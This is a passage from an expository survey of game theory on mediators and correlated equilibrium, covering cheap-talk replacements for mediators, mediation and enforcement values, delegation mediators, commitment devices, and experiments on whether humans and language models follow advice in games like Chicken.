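The 2006 paper gave the first two thresholds, and the later one improved or sharpened the others. Abraham and colleagues point out that the top row essentially follows from a secure computation protocol that Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson published in 1988, before Forges and Bárány proved their results for a single deviator.

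An impossibility result in the last column means that, for at least one game and one mediated equilibrium, no protocol of that kind works. Smaller groups may still succeed in other games. The punishments can also be empty threats.

These protocols still require trust. Players have to be sure that nobody can intercept their private messages, and in the smallest groups they must also trust whoever runs the public-key infrastructure. Abraham and colleagues argue that meeting these conditions may still be easier than finding a mediator. Three companies in a negotiation can hire an auditing firm as their mediator, but groups that form and dissolve quickly on the internet may not have time to find one.

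### Why some conversations cannot have a time limit

When the number of players is more than 2k + 3t but at most 3k + 3t, a punishment makes an exact copy possible, but the players can't always set a time limit. Abraham and colleagues prove this with a game in which three players each hold a share of a secret bit, and any two shares reveal it. Each player finishes by naming a bit. If all three are right, each gets 1. If only some are right, they get 2, and anyone who is wrong gets −3.

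A mediator can collect the shares and tell everyone the secret, or say "0" if the shares don't fit together. Honesty is then an equilibrium. Any two players can also punish the third by always naming 0, since a player who doesn't know the secret then gets at most −1/2 on average.

Suppose the players try to replace this mediator with a conversation of at most c rounds. Everyone must know the secret by the end, so there is a first round after which all three are sure to know it. Before that round, at least one player, say player 1, may still think both values possible. Now suppose that from this round on, player 2 sends the messages he would send if the secret were 0, while player 3 sends those she would send if it were 1.

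Player 1 can't tell whether the secret is 0 and player 3 is lying, or the secret is 1 and player 2 is lying. However she responds, she has some chance of naming the wrong bit in at least one of these cases, and if she does, the liar gets 2 instead of 1. Lying carries no risk, because the liar receives the other players' messages in the same round and so learns the secret anyway. By the time anyone notices the lie, it is too late for a punishment to deter it.

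The 2006 protocol avoids this by hiding which round matters, much as Vida and Forges do for two players. In each round, the players compute fresh shares, which are shares of the secret with probability α and of a dummy value otherwise. Nobody can tell which until the players exchange them. A player who lies in a dummy round learns nothing, and the others stop talking and punish her. With the payoffs above, a liar expects at most 2α − (1 − α)/2, which is no more than the honest payoff of 1 if α is at most 0.6. At 0.6, the conversation takes about 1.7 exchanges on average, but it has no maximum length. The designer has to know the payoffs to choose α.

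The result exposed a mistake in Ben-Porath's 2003 paper, whose protocol for three players can't work in general because it has a fixed number of rounds. Abraham and colleagues show that three players with a punishment can still copy the mediator in a Nash equilibrium if the conversation has no time limit. Geffner and Halpern report that Ben-Porath corrected his proof in 2021 for groups of four or more.

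Several of the other impossibility proofs use Byzantine agreement, which soldiers can't be sure of reaching through ordinary messages if a third or more of them are traitors. The original problem assumes that some soldiers are disloyal, but players in a game choose whether to cheat. Abraham and colleagues therefore design payoffs that make cheating profitable exactly when it would prevent agreement.

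Heller's *Minority-proof cheap-talk protocol* (2010) covers the case without unpredictable players. It gives a protocol that withstands coalitions of fewer than half the players and shows that, in general, no protocol can withstand coalitions of half the players. This matches the table's threshold of 2k when t = 0. In 2006, Abraham and colleagues doubted an earlier version of the impossibility proof because its argument seemed to rule out approximate protocols that cryptography makes possible. In a later paper, they credit Heller with the result and extend it to groups with unpredictable players.

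### Networks without a common clock

All these protocols assume that players talk in rounds and that every message arrives before the next round begins. On the internet, a message may take any amount of time. Such delays can change how people play even when every message arrives. In an online second-price auction, for example, a seller who sees bids of $50 and $100 can quickly add a fake bid of $99 and raise the price from $50 to $99.

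*Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018) models delays as the choices of a scheduler, which decides when each player can act and when each message arrives, but must eventually deliver every message. Nobody knows how likely different delays are, so the players' strategies must be an equilibrium whatever the scheduler does. A protocol copies the mediator if the set of outcome distributions that the possible delays can produce is the same with the protocol as with the mediator.

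Without a clock, players can't distinguish an honest player whose messages are late from a cheat who has sent none. If up to d players may never speak, the others must be able to continue after hearing from n − d. The d players they leave out might all be honest, and d of those they have heard from might be lying. Applying the earlier count to these n − d players gives n − d > 3d, or n > 4d. The argument is rough, but this is the right threshold for an exact copy.

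| | Exact copy, common clock | Exact copy, no common clock | Approximate copy, no common clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No punishment** | 3k + 3t | 4k + 4t | 3k + 3t |
| **Known payoffs and a punishment** | 2k + 3t | 3k + 4t | 2k + 3t |

The second row depends on what happens if the talk never ends, for example when a player is waiting for a message that a cheat never sent. The rules may give each player a default move in such cases, or players may leave instructions, like a will, that take effect if they never get to act. Aumann and Hart took the second approach in their work on long conversations.

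A will can contain a punishment, which discourages players from stalling the conversation. The punishment works only if enough players carry it out, so the protocol must ensure that either all honest players finish or none do. With default moves, a punishment strategy lowers the threshold only if the default moves are the punishment. That may suit some games, but in Byzantine agreement it seems more natural that a soldier who never reaches a decision gets no later chance to make one.

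*Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (Geffner and Halpern, 2021) proves that the threshold of 4k + 4t players can't be lowered in general. Secure computation has a similar limit, but Geffner and Halpern found no simple way to apply it to games, so they had to use a weaker kind of security that protects against groups of exactly k + t cheaters.

A protocol that is safe against groups of a given size can be unsafe against smaller ones. In one example, the players compute an output that contains everyone's secret bits in a code that any t players, but no fewer, can break together. The players then announce their bits. A group of t learns nothing new from the announcement because it could already decode the bits, but a smaller group does.

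### What a coalition believes when something goes wrong

The thresholds above are for versions of Nash equilibrium, which don't specify what players would do after an unexpected message. Geffner and Halpern (2023) prove that, without a mediator, players can copy any k-resilient sequential equilibrium that uses one if there are more than 3k players with a common clock, or more than 4k without a common clock. As in most of the earlier protocols, the probabilities must be rational numbers. These thresholds match the limits for Nash equilibrium, so requiring players to act optimally after unexpected messages doesn't increase the number of players needed.

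For a single deviator and a common clock, this means four players rather than Gerardi's five. Laclau and colleagues had also reached four, but fully proved the result only for a weaker kind of equilibrium.

One of Geffner and Halpern's examples shows why surprises matter. With four players and k = 1, each player picks a number from 1 to 4. Everyone gets 0 if the group picks at least three different numbers, and 1 otherwise. A mediator gives each player a different number at random. Nobody can gain by disobeying alone, because the other three numbers are all different. But suppose the players exchange messages among themselves to replace the mediator, and Alice receives a garbled one. If she suspects that the fault has led Bob and Carol to pick the same number, she will want to match another player's number, hoping to get 1.

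Geffner and Halpern solve this by giving coalitions what they call paranoid beliefs. A coalition that notices something wrong believes that the other players sent faulty messages only to its own members and were honest with each other. Alice therefore expects Bob, Carol and Dave to end up with three different numbers whatever she does, and she has no reason to disobey. Geffner and Halpern prove that for every strategy in a game with talk, such beliefs are consistent with small trembles, as sequential equilibrium requires.

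This shows that some reasonable beliefs support the protocol, but real players may not hold them. If Alice's message was garbled because the network was failing, Bob and Carol may well have received garbled messages too.

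## How much a mediator is worth, and mediators that act for players

Replacing a mediator can take eleven parallel conversations or thousands of envelopes, so it is natural to ask how much players gain from having one. Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2008), in *On the Value of Correlation*, proposed two measures, both based on the players' total expected payoff:

mediation value = (best total in a correlated equilibrium) / (best total in a Nash equilibrium)

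enforcement value = (best total of any outcome) / (best total in a correlated equilibrium)

The mediation value measures how much players gain from good advice, and the enforcement value measures how much more they would gain if someone could make them obey. In Chicken, the players' total payoff is 6 in the best Nash equilibrium, 20/3 in the best correlated equilibrium and 8 at (C, C). The mediation value is therefore (20/3)/6 = 10/9, and the enforcement value is 8/(20/3) = 6/5.

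These ratios make sense mainly when no payoff is negative, and they depend on which outcome we score as zero. Adding 10 to every payoff in Chicken gives neither driver a reason to behave differently, but it lowers the mediation value from 1.11 to about 1.03. When we use these ratios, we also assume that players without a mediator would find their best Nash equilibrium. If Alice and Bob can't agree on who dares and toss private coins instead, their total is 5, and the mediator raises it by a third. Ashlagi and colleagues call this choice of baseline a matter of taste.

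### Two players with two actions each

Ashlagi and colleagues proved that the mediation value is at most 4/3 in games of this size with no negative payoffs. Versions of Chicken come as close to this bound as we like. In the table below, e is a small positive number.

| | Bob: C | Bob: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: C** | 1, 1 | e, 1 + e |
| **Alice: D** | 1 + e, e | 0, 0 |

The pairs (D, C) and (C, D) are Nash equilibria, each with a total payoff of 1 + 2e. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver tosses a fair coin, and the expected total is only 1 + e. The obedience inequalities are the same as before, so a mediator can recommend (C, C) at most a third of the time. If e is below 1/2, the best mediator again draws (C, C), (C, D) and (D, C) with equal probability, for an expected total of (2 + 2(1 + 2e))/3 = 4(1 + e)/3.

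| e | Best Nash total | Best correlated total | Mediation value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 1.667 | 1.111 |
| 0.1 | 1.20 | 1.467 | 1.222 |
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 1.347 | 1.320 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 1.333 | 1.333 |

The first row is the Chicken game used so far, with its payoffs divided by 4. As e shrinks, (C, C) becomes almost twice as good as the lopsided pairs. A driver gains only e by daring when the other chickens out, but any gain prevents (C, C) from being a Nash equilibrium. If e is exactly 0, a driver gains nothing by daring, so the drivers can play (C, C) without a mediator and the mediation value drops to 1.

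The proof of the bound uses an earlier result by Peeters and Potters. In a game with two actions per player, advice can raise the total only if there are two pure Nash equilibria in opposite corners of the table. The set of correlated equilibria then has five extreme points. Three of them are Nash equilibria, so the proof only has to check the other two.

### When the value has no limit

Adding a third player, or a third action for one of two players, removes the bound. In the three-player example below, player 1 chooses the row, player 2 chooses L or R, and player 3 chooses X or Y. Each cell lists the payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3.

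| | L and X | R and X | L and Y | R and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 5, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 0 |

In every Nash equilibrium, players 2 and 3 choose L and X, and everybody gets 0. A mediator can toss one coin to choose player 1's row and another to choose between "R and X" and "L and Y" for players 2 and 3. The average total payoff is then (2 + 1 + 1 + 8 + 5)/4 = 4.25, so the mediation value is infinite.

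The scheme works because player 1 doesn't see the second coin. Whichever row she hears, both rows give her 3 on average. If she saw the coin, she would play Top against R and X, and player 3 would then want to switch to Y. She would play Bottom against L and Y, and player 2 would then want to switch to R.

With two players, the best Nash total can be 0 only if every payoff in the game is 0, but the mediation value can still be as large as we like. In one game from the family that Ashlagi and colleagues use, the best Nash equilibrium has a total of 4, and one cell gives player 1 a payoff of 2,500. In the only Nash equilibrium that reaches this cell, player 1 chooses the cell's row one time in 100 and player 2 chooses its column one time in 2,501. Because they choose independently, they almost never reach the cell. A mediator can make these choices coincide, so that the players reach the cell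 one time in 100 and their total is about 29.

Ashlagi and colleagues designed these games to show how much advice can achieve, so we can't infer from these examples what it achieves in a typical game.

### Choosing between crowded roads

Congestion games are closer to practical uses of a mediator. In the simple version, each player picks one facility, such as a road or a server, and her payoff depends only on how many players pick the same one.

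Suppose three drivers choose between a main road and a back road. A driver on the main road gets 24 if she is alone, 12 if one other driver is there and 0 if both others are. A driver on the back road always gets 8. In the best Nash equilibrium, two drivers take the main road, for a total of 12 + 12 + 8 = 32. The total would be 40 with only one driver on the main road, but then another would switch to it. A mediator can choose at random among the six ways of splitting the drivers so that neither road is empty. A driver sent to the back road gets 8. If she switched, she would find both of the others on the main road a third of the time and only one of them otherwise, so she would also get 8 on average. The drivers are therefore willing to obey, and the average total is 36.

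| Players | Facilities | Highest possible mediation value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Two | 4/3 |
| 2 | Any number | No more than 2 |
| 2 | Any number, and crowding never raises payoffs | 1 |
| 3 | Two, and crowding never raises payoffs | No limit |
| Any number | Two, and each extra user lowers payoffs by a fixed amount (or not at all) | No more than about 1.618 |

The example with three drivers belongs in the last row. Its mediation value of at least 9/8 is the highest that Ashlagi and colleagues found there, so the true maximum could be much lower than 1.618. In a 2005 conference version, they stated the "no limit" result for three or more players and two or more facilities, but the 2008 paper proves it only for three players and two facilities and leaves the rest as a conjecture.

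When all facilities are identical, a mediator's advice sometimes achieves the highest possible total payoff. In one example, six players choose between two facilities, and each user of a facility gets 1.5, 1, 4, 4.5, 4.5 or 3 as the number of users rises from one to six. Putting one player on one facility and five on the other gives the maximum total of 24. The lone player would rather join the others, because she would get 3 instead of 1.5. But if the mediator picks the lone player and her facility at random, and tells each player only which facility to use, nobody knows whether she is the lone player. Each player then expects 4 on average from obeying and 4/3 from switching.

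In other congestion games, a mediator can't improve the outcome. *The Power of Mediation in an Extended El Farol Game* (2013) calculates both values for people deciding whether to go to a bar that may be crowded. For some costs, the best correlated equilibrium is the best Nash equilibrium.

All these figures are for a mediator that picks the best correlated equilibrium. *The Price of Mediation* (2014) considers inept or self-interested mediators, and compares the worst correlated equilibrium with the worst Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, a mediator could draw (D, D), (C, D) and (D, C) with equal probability. The drivers would crash a third of the time, and their payoffs would total only 4 on average, compared with 5 in the worst Nash equilibrium. Even so, neither driver could gain by disobeying alone.

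### Advice that nobody would follow

In a prisoner's dilemma, even the best adviser is useless. Suppose the payoffs are as follows.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Alice defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

As in Aumann's prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium. It is also the only Nash equilibrium, so the players' total payoff is 2 with or without a mediator, and the mediation value is 1. Somebody who could force both players to cooperate would raise the total to 4, so the enforcement value is 2. If mutual cooperation paid each player x instead, and a lone defector x + 1, the enforcement value would be x, which can be arbitrarily large. Ashlagi and colleagues show that the enforcement value can also be unlimited in three-player games where no player has an action that is always best.

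### Handing over the move

A mediator can close this gap without forcing anyone to take part. In *Strong mediated equilibrium*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009) study mediators that can move on behalf of players who delegate to them. Those players can't change their minds after the mediator acts, and the others choose their own moves.

Suppose a mediator in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects on behalf of the delegating player if only one does. Each player can now cooperate, defect, or delegate.

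| | Bob delegates | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice delegates** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Alice cooperates** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Alice defects** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating directly is always worse than defecting, so we can rule it out. If both players delegate, each gets 2 and would get only 1 by defecting instead, so this is an equilibrium. If both defect, each gets 1 and would still get 1 by delegating alone, so the old outcome is an equilibrium too. There are no others, because if Bob delegates with positive probability q, Alice expects 1 + q from delegating and 1 from defecting, so she strictly prefers to delegate.

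The bad equilibrium is fragile, because any chance that the other player will delegate breaks it. Delegating is never worse than defecting in this game and is sometimes better. In the tests in *CoopEval* (2026), language models propose and vote on mediators with rules of this form.

An adviser can't copy this scheme because the players move simultaneously, so it can't change Alice's advice after Bob disobeys. A delegation mediator knows who has delegated before it acts, so it can make Alice's move depend on whether Bob has delegated. As *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that a mediator who learns only who has delegated can implement any mediated equilibrium (an equilibrium in which everyone delegates). They also showed that in symmetric games, some mediated equilibrium always achieves the highest possible total payoff.

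### Keeping coalitions in

Monderer and Tennenholtz were mainly interested in strong equilibria, which are resilient to deviations by coalitions of any size. Few games have such an equilibrium without a mediator. The two showed that delegating to a mediator creates one in several classes of games.

In Chicken, advice fails this test because the drivers could agree to both chicken out instead of following it. A delegation mediator can play (C, C) if both drivers delegate, and dare for the one who delegates if only one does. A driver who doesn't delegate then gets at most 1, and the drivers can't both get more than 4 by deviating together.

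Now suppose three villagers can each pay 1 towards a road, and each payment is worth 0.6 to every villager. A villager acting alone always loses by paying. A mediator pays for all three if all delegate, and otherwise pays for nobody. If all delegate, each gets 1.8 − 1 = 0.8. One villager who stays out gets at most 0. Two who stay out together can get only 0.2 each, by both paying, so no group has a reason to leave.

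Delegation can't protect every fair outcome. Suppose each of three players names one of the others, and two players who name each other get 1/2 each, while the third gets nothing. A mediator acting for all three could pick a pair at random, which gives everyone 1/3 on average. But any two players could stop delegating, name each other and get 1/2 for certain. The mediator couldn't prevent this, because it would control only the third player's move.

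In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz (2007) compare delegation mediators with different information. One application is a network router that sends traffic on its users' behalf. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz found a natural class of these mediators that can achieve fair and efficient outcomes in a very wide class of games. The outcomes are stable in an even stricter sense, in which a coalition can't help one member without hurting another.

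In *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues measure how close delegation comes to full central control when players share machines. They rank delegation as more powerful than a correlation device but less powerful than a central authority.

### Commitments without a shared mediator

Players can also delegate to separate agents. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes a divorce in which each spouse may hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates if the other side has also hired a flexible lawyer and is aggressive otherwise. If the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, both spouses hiring flexible lawyers is an equilibrium, and they cooperate without sharing a mediator.

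Such commitments have to be well defined. If two shops each promise to charge $50 less than the other, they cannot both keep their promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by letting each device respond to the other player's choice of device rather than to the resulting action.

Their theorem covers every two-player game with finitely many actions. For each game, there is one set of devices whose equilibria produce every possible pair of average payoffs that gives both players at least their minmax levels. Players can always decline to commit. The construction works as follows:

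1. Each player submits a proposed distribution of action pairs, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action.
2. If the proposals match, the devices add the two numbers and drop any whole part. The result selects an action pair from the distribution.
3. If the proposals differ, or if either player declines to commit, both play their fallback actions.

In equilibrium, both players propose the same distribution and pick their numbers uniformly at random, so neither can influence the draw, as in a jointly controlled lottery. They draw their fallback actions from the mixed strategies that hold the other player to her minmax level, so neither can gain by proposing a different distribution.

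Commitment devices also make the coin toss work in Aumann's prisoner's dilemma, where it failed as advice. Both players can propose a coin toss to decide which of them defects while the other cooperates. This gives each player 3 on average, and the loser cannot back out.

Devices can also convey private information. In another example, a treasure lies in one of three places with equal probability, and two people must meet there to dig it up. Each knows only whether it is at her own home. Without communication, they can find it at most two-thirds of the time. Each player can instead let a device choose where she goes. A stubborn device keeps her at home. A flexible device sends her to the other player's home if the other player's device is stubborn, and to the third place if both devices are flexible. If each player chooses the stubborn device only when the treasure is at her home, they always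 find it.

Forges extended the theorem to private information in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013). If players commit after learning their types, they can achieve exactly the feasible payoffs that give no type a reason to lie and that every type prefers to punishment.

All this works only if each device can recognise the other. Players also face a vast choice of equilibria and must settle on the same proposal. Kalai and colleagues suggest they could do this by talking first, as people do before signing a contract.

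### The cost of punishing outsiders

Delegation mediators get players to participate by threatening to punish those who don't. Unlike many punishments in the talking protocols, this threat is credible, because the mediator follows its rule automatically. By contrast, *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) proposes a mediator that announces strategies and payments, and the paper acknowledges that the other players' response to a deviator may not be credible.

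A credible punishment can still hurt the players who delegated. It doesn't in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is a lone delegator's best move anyway. But in the village, if one villager stays out, the other two get nothing under the mediator's rule, whereas they would get 0.2 each if the mediator still paid for them. They lose this even if the third villager stayed out only because she had never heard of the mediator.

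The mediator can't drop the punishment entirely. If it always paid for the remaining two, a villager would get 1.2 by staying out instead of 0.8 by delegating. But it could soften the rule by paying for them with a probability of just under two-thirds. The outsider would then expect slightly less than 0.8, and the two delegators would lose about 0.07 each on average instead of 0.2. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) instead uses a mediator that changes delegators' actions only in ways that make none of them worse off.

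In Chicken, the threat puts a delegator at risk. If Alice delegates but Bob doesn't, and he dares anyway, the mediator dares for her and they crash. She would have got 1 by chickening out herself. So if she expects Bob to dare, she will not delegate, and both of the original pure equilibria survive.

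## Whether players follow a mediator's advice: experiments

A mediator's advice works only if players trust each other to obey it. Economists have tested the extent of this trust in the laboratory, mostly with versions of the game Chicken.

Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended play and correlated equilibria*, gave people private advice and compared how they played against human and programmed opponents. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, varied the quality of the advice. Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024), in *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*, compared private advice with a public lottery. It revises the Chicken part of a 2013 study by Bone, Drouvelis and Ray, *Coordination in 2 x 2 Games by Following Recommendations from Correlated Equilibria*, which also covered two versions of another coordination game.

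The table shows one player's payoff in points. C again stands for chickening out and D for daring, although the actions were called X and Y in the last two experiments.

| | Both play C | C against D | D against C | Both play D | Mixed Nash equilibrium | Public coin | Best private advice tested, if followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cason and Sharma** | 39 | 9 | 48 | 3 | 21 | 28.5 | 31.1 |
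| **Duffy and Feltovich** | 7 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 5.4 | 6 | 6.33 |
| **Bone and colleagues** | 14 | 11 | 17 | 2 | 13.25 | 14 | 14 |

The last column covers only advice that is a correlated equilibrium.

### Doubts about the other player

Cason and Sharma's mediator recommended (C, C) a quarter of the time and each lopsided pair 37.5% of the time. According to Duffy and Feltovich, participants followed the advice about 80% of the time against human opponents. They earned well above the mixed Nash payoff, but less than the 31.1 points they would have earned if everyone had always followed it.

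Cason and Sharma then replaced the human opponents with robots that always followed their recommendations, and the participants followed their own recommendations too. One possible reason is that people care about another person's earnings but not a robot's. To test this, they paid the robots' earnings to other participants, and people still followed the advice. Cason and Sharma therefore attribute the earlier disobedience to doubt about what the other player would do, rather than concern for the other player's payoff. But Duffy and Feltovich think that doubt, social preferences and mistakes all played some part.

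With these payoffs, even slight doubt that the other player will obey can give a player a reason to disobey. A player who hears C knows there is a 0.4 probability that the other player also heard C. If he is certain to obey, she expects 21 from either action and has no reason to disobey. If he instead obeys only 80% of the time, whatever he hears, he chickens out with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, so she expects 22.2 from chickening out and 22.8 from daring. A participant who correctly predicted the usual rate of obedience would therefore have had a small reason to disobey.

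### Which advice people followed

Duffy and Feltovich recruited 192 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. Each played 40 rounds against changing opponents, received advice in 20 of those rounds, and earned $1 per point in two randomly chosen rounds. The instructions gave the odds of each pair of recommendations, and a quiz checked that participants knew the advice was optional.

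Each participant received one of four kinds of advice. The "very good" advice is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play C would rather dare. The table shows what a player gains by obeying if the other player also obeys.

| Advice | Chances of (C, C), (C, D), (D, C), (D, D) | Payoff if both obey | Gain from obeying C | Obedience to C | Gain from obeying D | Obedience to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
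| **Good** | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 6.33 | 0.50 | 73.2% | 2.00 | 73.5% |
| **Nash** | 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 6.00 | 3.00 | 77.7% | 2.00 | 56.7% |
| **Bad** | 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 4.80 | 3.00 | 63.1% | 0.33 | 47.7% |
| **Very good** | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 6.80 | −1.44 | 60.8% | 2.00 | 51.1% |

Players who ignored the advice would still match it some of the time by chance. If they played the mixed Nash equilibrium, they would chicken out 60% of the time, so they would match advice to play C 60% of the time and advice to play D 40% of the time. Participants followed the good advice and the Nash advice much more often than this. They followed the other two kinds only slightly more often, and with the very good advice, obedience to C fell from about 75% in the early rounds to just over half. This decline suggests participants were not simply trying to please the experimenters.

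The response to bad advice is harder for the theory to explain, because bad advice is also a correlated equilibrium, like the good advice. A player told to play C loses 3 points by disobeying the bad advice and only half a point by disobeying the good advice, yet participants obeyed the good advice more often. Duffy and Feltovich conclude that people typically follow advice only if it is a correlated equilibrium and pays more than the available Nash equilibria. A referee suggested a simpler explanation, which is that good and Nash advice require players to reason only about certainties and even chances, while the other two kinds involve probabilities in thirds or ninths.

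The evidence is also weaker than one would expect from the number of participants. Duffy and Feltovich ran four sessions for each kind of advice and treated each session as one observation in their main tests of obedience. With four sessions, the lowest possible p-value in these tests is 0.0625, so even the clearest results miss the usual 5% threshold.

Bone and colleagues tried to make private advice and a public lottery equally attractive. In their game, both give 14 points if players obey, and a player who disobeys the private advice expects to lose 3 points whether she is told to play C or D. Their 96 participants, at the University of York, played 20 rounds each.

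| | Obedience to C | Obedience to D | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public lottery** | 87.7% | 69.2% | 78.4% |
| **Private advice** | 75.4% | 65.2% | 71.9% |
| **Mixed Nash equilibrium, ignoring advice** | 75% | 25% | |

The overall difference between the two devices was not statistically significant, but the difference in obedience to C was. A player who hears C from the public lottery knows that the other player has heard D, and she would lose 9 points by disobeying if he obeys. With private advice, participants who heard C played C about as often as players in the mixed equilibrium would. Advice to play D had much more effect. The mixed equilibrium is a theoretical benchmark, because Bone and colleagues did not observe the game without advice.

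### Why payoffs hardly rose

In Duffy and Feltovich's experiment, participants followed advice most of the time but earned little more than without it. They averaged 5.39 points without advice and 5.44 with good advice. The Nash advice produced the highest average, 5.65, which is still below the 6 points that obedient players would earn with a public coin. Average payoffs did not differ significantly among the four kinds of advice.

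Both players in a pair followed the good advice only 53% of the time. The advice made the lopsided pairs of choices more common, but it cut crashes only from 15.9% to 14.0% of rounds, and both players chickened out together less often. Still, obeying made sense for each participant, since those who followed the good advice or the Nash advice more often tended to choose better replies to their opponents' actual choices.

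Bone and colleagues' participants earned less than they would have in the mixed equilibrium. Converted back into points, their average earnings were about 13.0 per round with the public lottery and 12.5 with private advice, compared with 13.25 in that equilibrium. The two players in this game average 14 points each unless both dare, so these figures imply that both dared in about 8% of rounds with the public lottery and 12.5% with private advice, compared with 6.25% in the mixed equilibrium. The advice led many more people to dare, but some of those advised to play C dared as well. Advice that people follow only partly can therefore leave them worse off than mixing independently in equilibrium.

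Of these experiments, only Cason and Sharma's produced payoffs well above those of the mixed Nash equilibrium. Their game also offered the largest gain over that equilibrium from full obedience, 48% per player, compared with 17% for Duffy and Feltovich's good advice and 6% in Bone and colleagues' game.

A mediator might avoid the problem by asking players to commit to following its recommendations before they hear them, but people may not agree to this either. Bone and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Georgalos, Ray and Sen Gupta in which participants did not commit to a device that chose at random between a Nash outcome and others near it.

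### Correlation without advice

Duffy and Feltovich found that the two players' choices in the rounds without advice were no more correlated than chance would predict. In Aumann's 1987 argument, any information players have can link their actions, but no such link appeared between strangers who met for one round at a time. This does not contradict his theorem, since independent play can also be a correlated equilibrium.

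Players can correlate their choices by talking privately. Duffy and Feltovich describe a 1998 experiment by Moreno and Wooders in which three players each chose heads or tails. Players 1 and 2 each gained 1 if all three choices matched and lost 1 otherwise. Player 3's payoff was the negative of their total. If everyone tosses a private fair coin, all three match a quarter of the time, and players 1 and 2 expect to lose half a point each. If players 1 and 2 secretly agree on a random side, they match player 3 half the time and break even on average.

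Before choosing, participants could message either or both of the other players. The choices of players 1 and 2 were highly correlated, so the mixed Nash equilibrium described the results poorly. A version of correlated equilibrium that also rules out certain deviations by coalitions described them best.

### A model that allows some disobedience

People follow good advice three times out of four, so exact obedience is too strict a standard for them. Quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, allows for imperfect choices but not for correlation, because players still randomise independently. In its most common form, logit, a player chooses action a with a probability proportional to exp(β · v(a)), where v(a) is the action's expected payoff. If β is 0, she chooses every action with equal probability. As β grows, she increasingly chooses the actions with the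 highest expected payoffs.

Zhao and colleagues instead loosen the obedience inequalities. In their correlated quantal response equilibrium, each player has an allowance γ(a) for each action a. A distribution p is acceptable if, for every player, every recommendation a and every alternative b,

Σ p(a, s) · [u(b, s) − u(a, s)] ≤ γ(a).

The left side is the average gain from switching to b after hearing a, multiplied by the probability of hearing a. A large gain is therefore acceptable if a is rarely recommended.

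Many distributions usually satisfy these inequalities. The model selects the one with the highest entropy, −Σ p log p, which is also the one closest to making all combinations of actions equally likely. There is always exactly one such distribution. If every allowance is 0, it is an ordinary correlated equilibrium, and if the allowances are large enough, it makes all combinations equally likely.

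In the original game of Chicken, with payoffs of 4, 1, 5 and 0, the mixed equilibrium makes all four pairs of actions equally likely. Under this selection rule, the model therefore predicts that equilibrium whatever the allowances, so it could not describe two drivers who followed the mediator's advice and never crashed.

### How well the model fits

Zhao and colleagues compared their model with the logit model on published results for twelve two-player games with two actions each. Selten and Chmura had collected these from 108 groups of eight people, who each played 200 rounds. Zhao and colleagues also collected 201,600 decisions in the same games from six OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the "mini" version of each. (Their introduction describes all six as GPT-5.x.)

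They measured fit with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when a predicted distribution matches the observed one exactly and grows as the match gets worse.

| Players | Distributions fitted | Average divergence, correlated model | Average divergence, logit model | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two humans** | 12 | 0.0040 | 0.0093 | Correlated, by 57% |
| **Two AI models** | 432 | 0.2353 | 0.2425 | Correlated, by 3% |
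| **A human and an AI model** | 144 | 0.1001 | 0.0890 | Logit, by 11% |

The correlated model does better in the comparison for humans partly because it is more flexible. In each game, it has four adjustable allowances to match four probabilities, only three of which can vary freely because they must add up to 1. The logit model can adjust only β. Zhao and colleagues also fitted and judged both models on the same data, so the results don't show which would better predict new play.

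A version with a single allowance for all players and actions makes a fairer comparison. Its average divergence on the human games is 0.0072, which is 23% below the logit model's. But it fits better than the logit model in only six of the twelve games, worse in five, and equally well in one to the four decimal places reported.

Both theories fit AI models poorly, which matters more than the small difference between them. The average divergence is more than 25 times as high as for humans with the logit model and almost 60 times as high with the correlated one.

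Zhao and colleagues calculated the human–AI results by multiplying how often humans chose each action by how often an AI model chose each action, rather than by having people play against AI models. Multiplying the frequencies treats the choices as independent, which suits the logit model because it makes the same assumption.

No mediator gave advice in any of these games. Each AI model received a fresh prompt with the payoffs, but no signal, no history and no information about which model it was facing. Any advantage of the correlated model is therefore not evidence that AI models follow recommendations. The earlier language-model studies that Zhao and colleagues review also concern other questions, such as cooperation in repeated games and coordination on a shared choice.

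The correlated model did better in larger games, where it again had many more parameters than the logit model. In seven two-player games with three to seven actions each, it fitted better in 111 of 147 pairings of AI models. The logit model fitted better in 24, and neither clearly fitted better in the remaining 12. In a three-player game, the correlated model fitted better in all 56 comparisons.

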